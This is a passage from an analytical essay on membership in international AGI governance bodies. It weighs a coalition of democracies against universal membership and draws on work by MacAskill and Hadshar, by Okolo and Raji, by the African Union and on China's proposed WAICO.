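The choice of members affects both how likely a body is to become tyrannical and whether outsiders have reason to accept it. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7, took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred took part in none. He argues that writers who say what "we" should do about AI often overlook this difference in power, and that states and technology companies may have little incentive to pursue a common goal.

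MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies, partly because they doubt that the United States would accept equal votes for everyone. They also fear that a global electorate would be more open to authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought a strong leader or the armed forces would govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. That is still a large minority, and survey answers don't show how governments would vote in an international body.

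Their other argument is that expanding a large coalition to include the whole world adds relatively little diversity. Replacing one dictator with a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. But the same reasoning gives little support to choosing a coalition over the United States alone, because the nine founders of MacAskill's joint project have about 760 million people, a little over twice the American population. The better reason to include allies is that they could resist an American government that turned authoritarian. Countries outside the coalition might also be able to resist if they had a share of the hardware.

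A coalition would also leave out more than 90% of the world's people. MacAskill's plan would offer outsiders benefits and promise to respect their sovereignty. Forethought sees this offer partly as a way to keep outsiders from attacking the project or stealing its models. But Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, so those governments would have little means of enforcing the promise.

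Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western countries and companies dominate AI governance and neglect the priorities of poorer countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Those countries often have to adopt systems that foreign companies trained on foreign data, and rules such as the European Union's AI Act can spread to them even if the rules don't suit local conditions. Okolo and Raji call for meaningful participation in decisions and redistribution of resources. A seat on a governing board would not be enough for a country that couldn't afford the experts and computers to use it well.

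The African Union, which has 55 members, set out its priorities in a 2024 AI strategy that covers unemployment, unequal access to AI, threats to local knowledge and culture, and environmental harm, including data centres' strain on water supplies. An inspectorate that looked only for dangerous training runs would do nothing about these problems. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the network of AI safety institutes, in which Kenya and Singapore are the only members from the Global South. The network concentrates on future risks from the most advanced models and has no mandate to monitor harm from existing systems.

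China presents itself as an alternative to the Western-led bodies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare its proposed organisation with 14 other AI institutions and agreements, using the formula

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much the founding documents emphasise it. WAICO scores +2 and the EU's AI Act scores −2. Six of the eight Western-led efforts also score zero on a separate measure of emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. WAICO would admit any sovereign state without requiring it to share certain values. But its score comes from an early statement of purpose, whereas several of the others had negotiated legal texts. As of June 2026, WAICO had not settled who would fund it or make its decisions.

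The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese contributors, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It criticises export controls and says that treating AI as a zero-sum contest makes countries less able and less willing to cooperate. China has its own reason to want universal membership, since many developing countries share its dislike of those controls. Those countries' complaints are no less valid because China supports them, but a forum that admitted everyone could still end up following one great power's lead.

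Universal membership also conflicts with a narrow mandate. Countries that want jobs, computers and fair access to AI have little reason to join a body that only restricts training runs, but adding tasks to attract them would give the body more power. Having an open organisation share benefits and a smaller one carry out inspections could reduce the conflict. Poorer countries might still object that richer ones had kept the important decisions for themselves.
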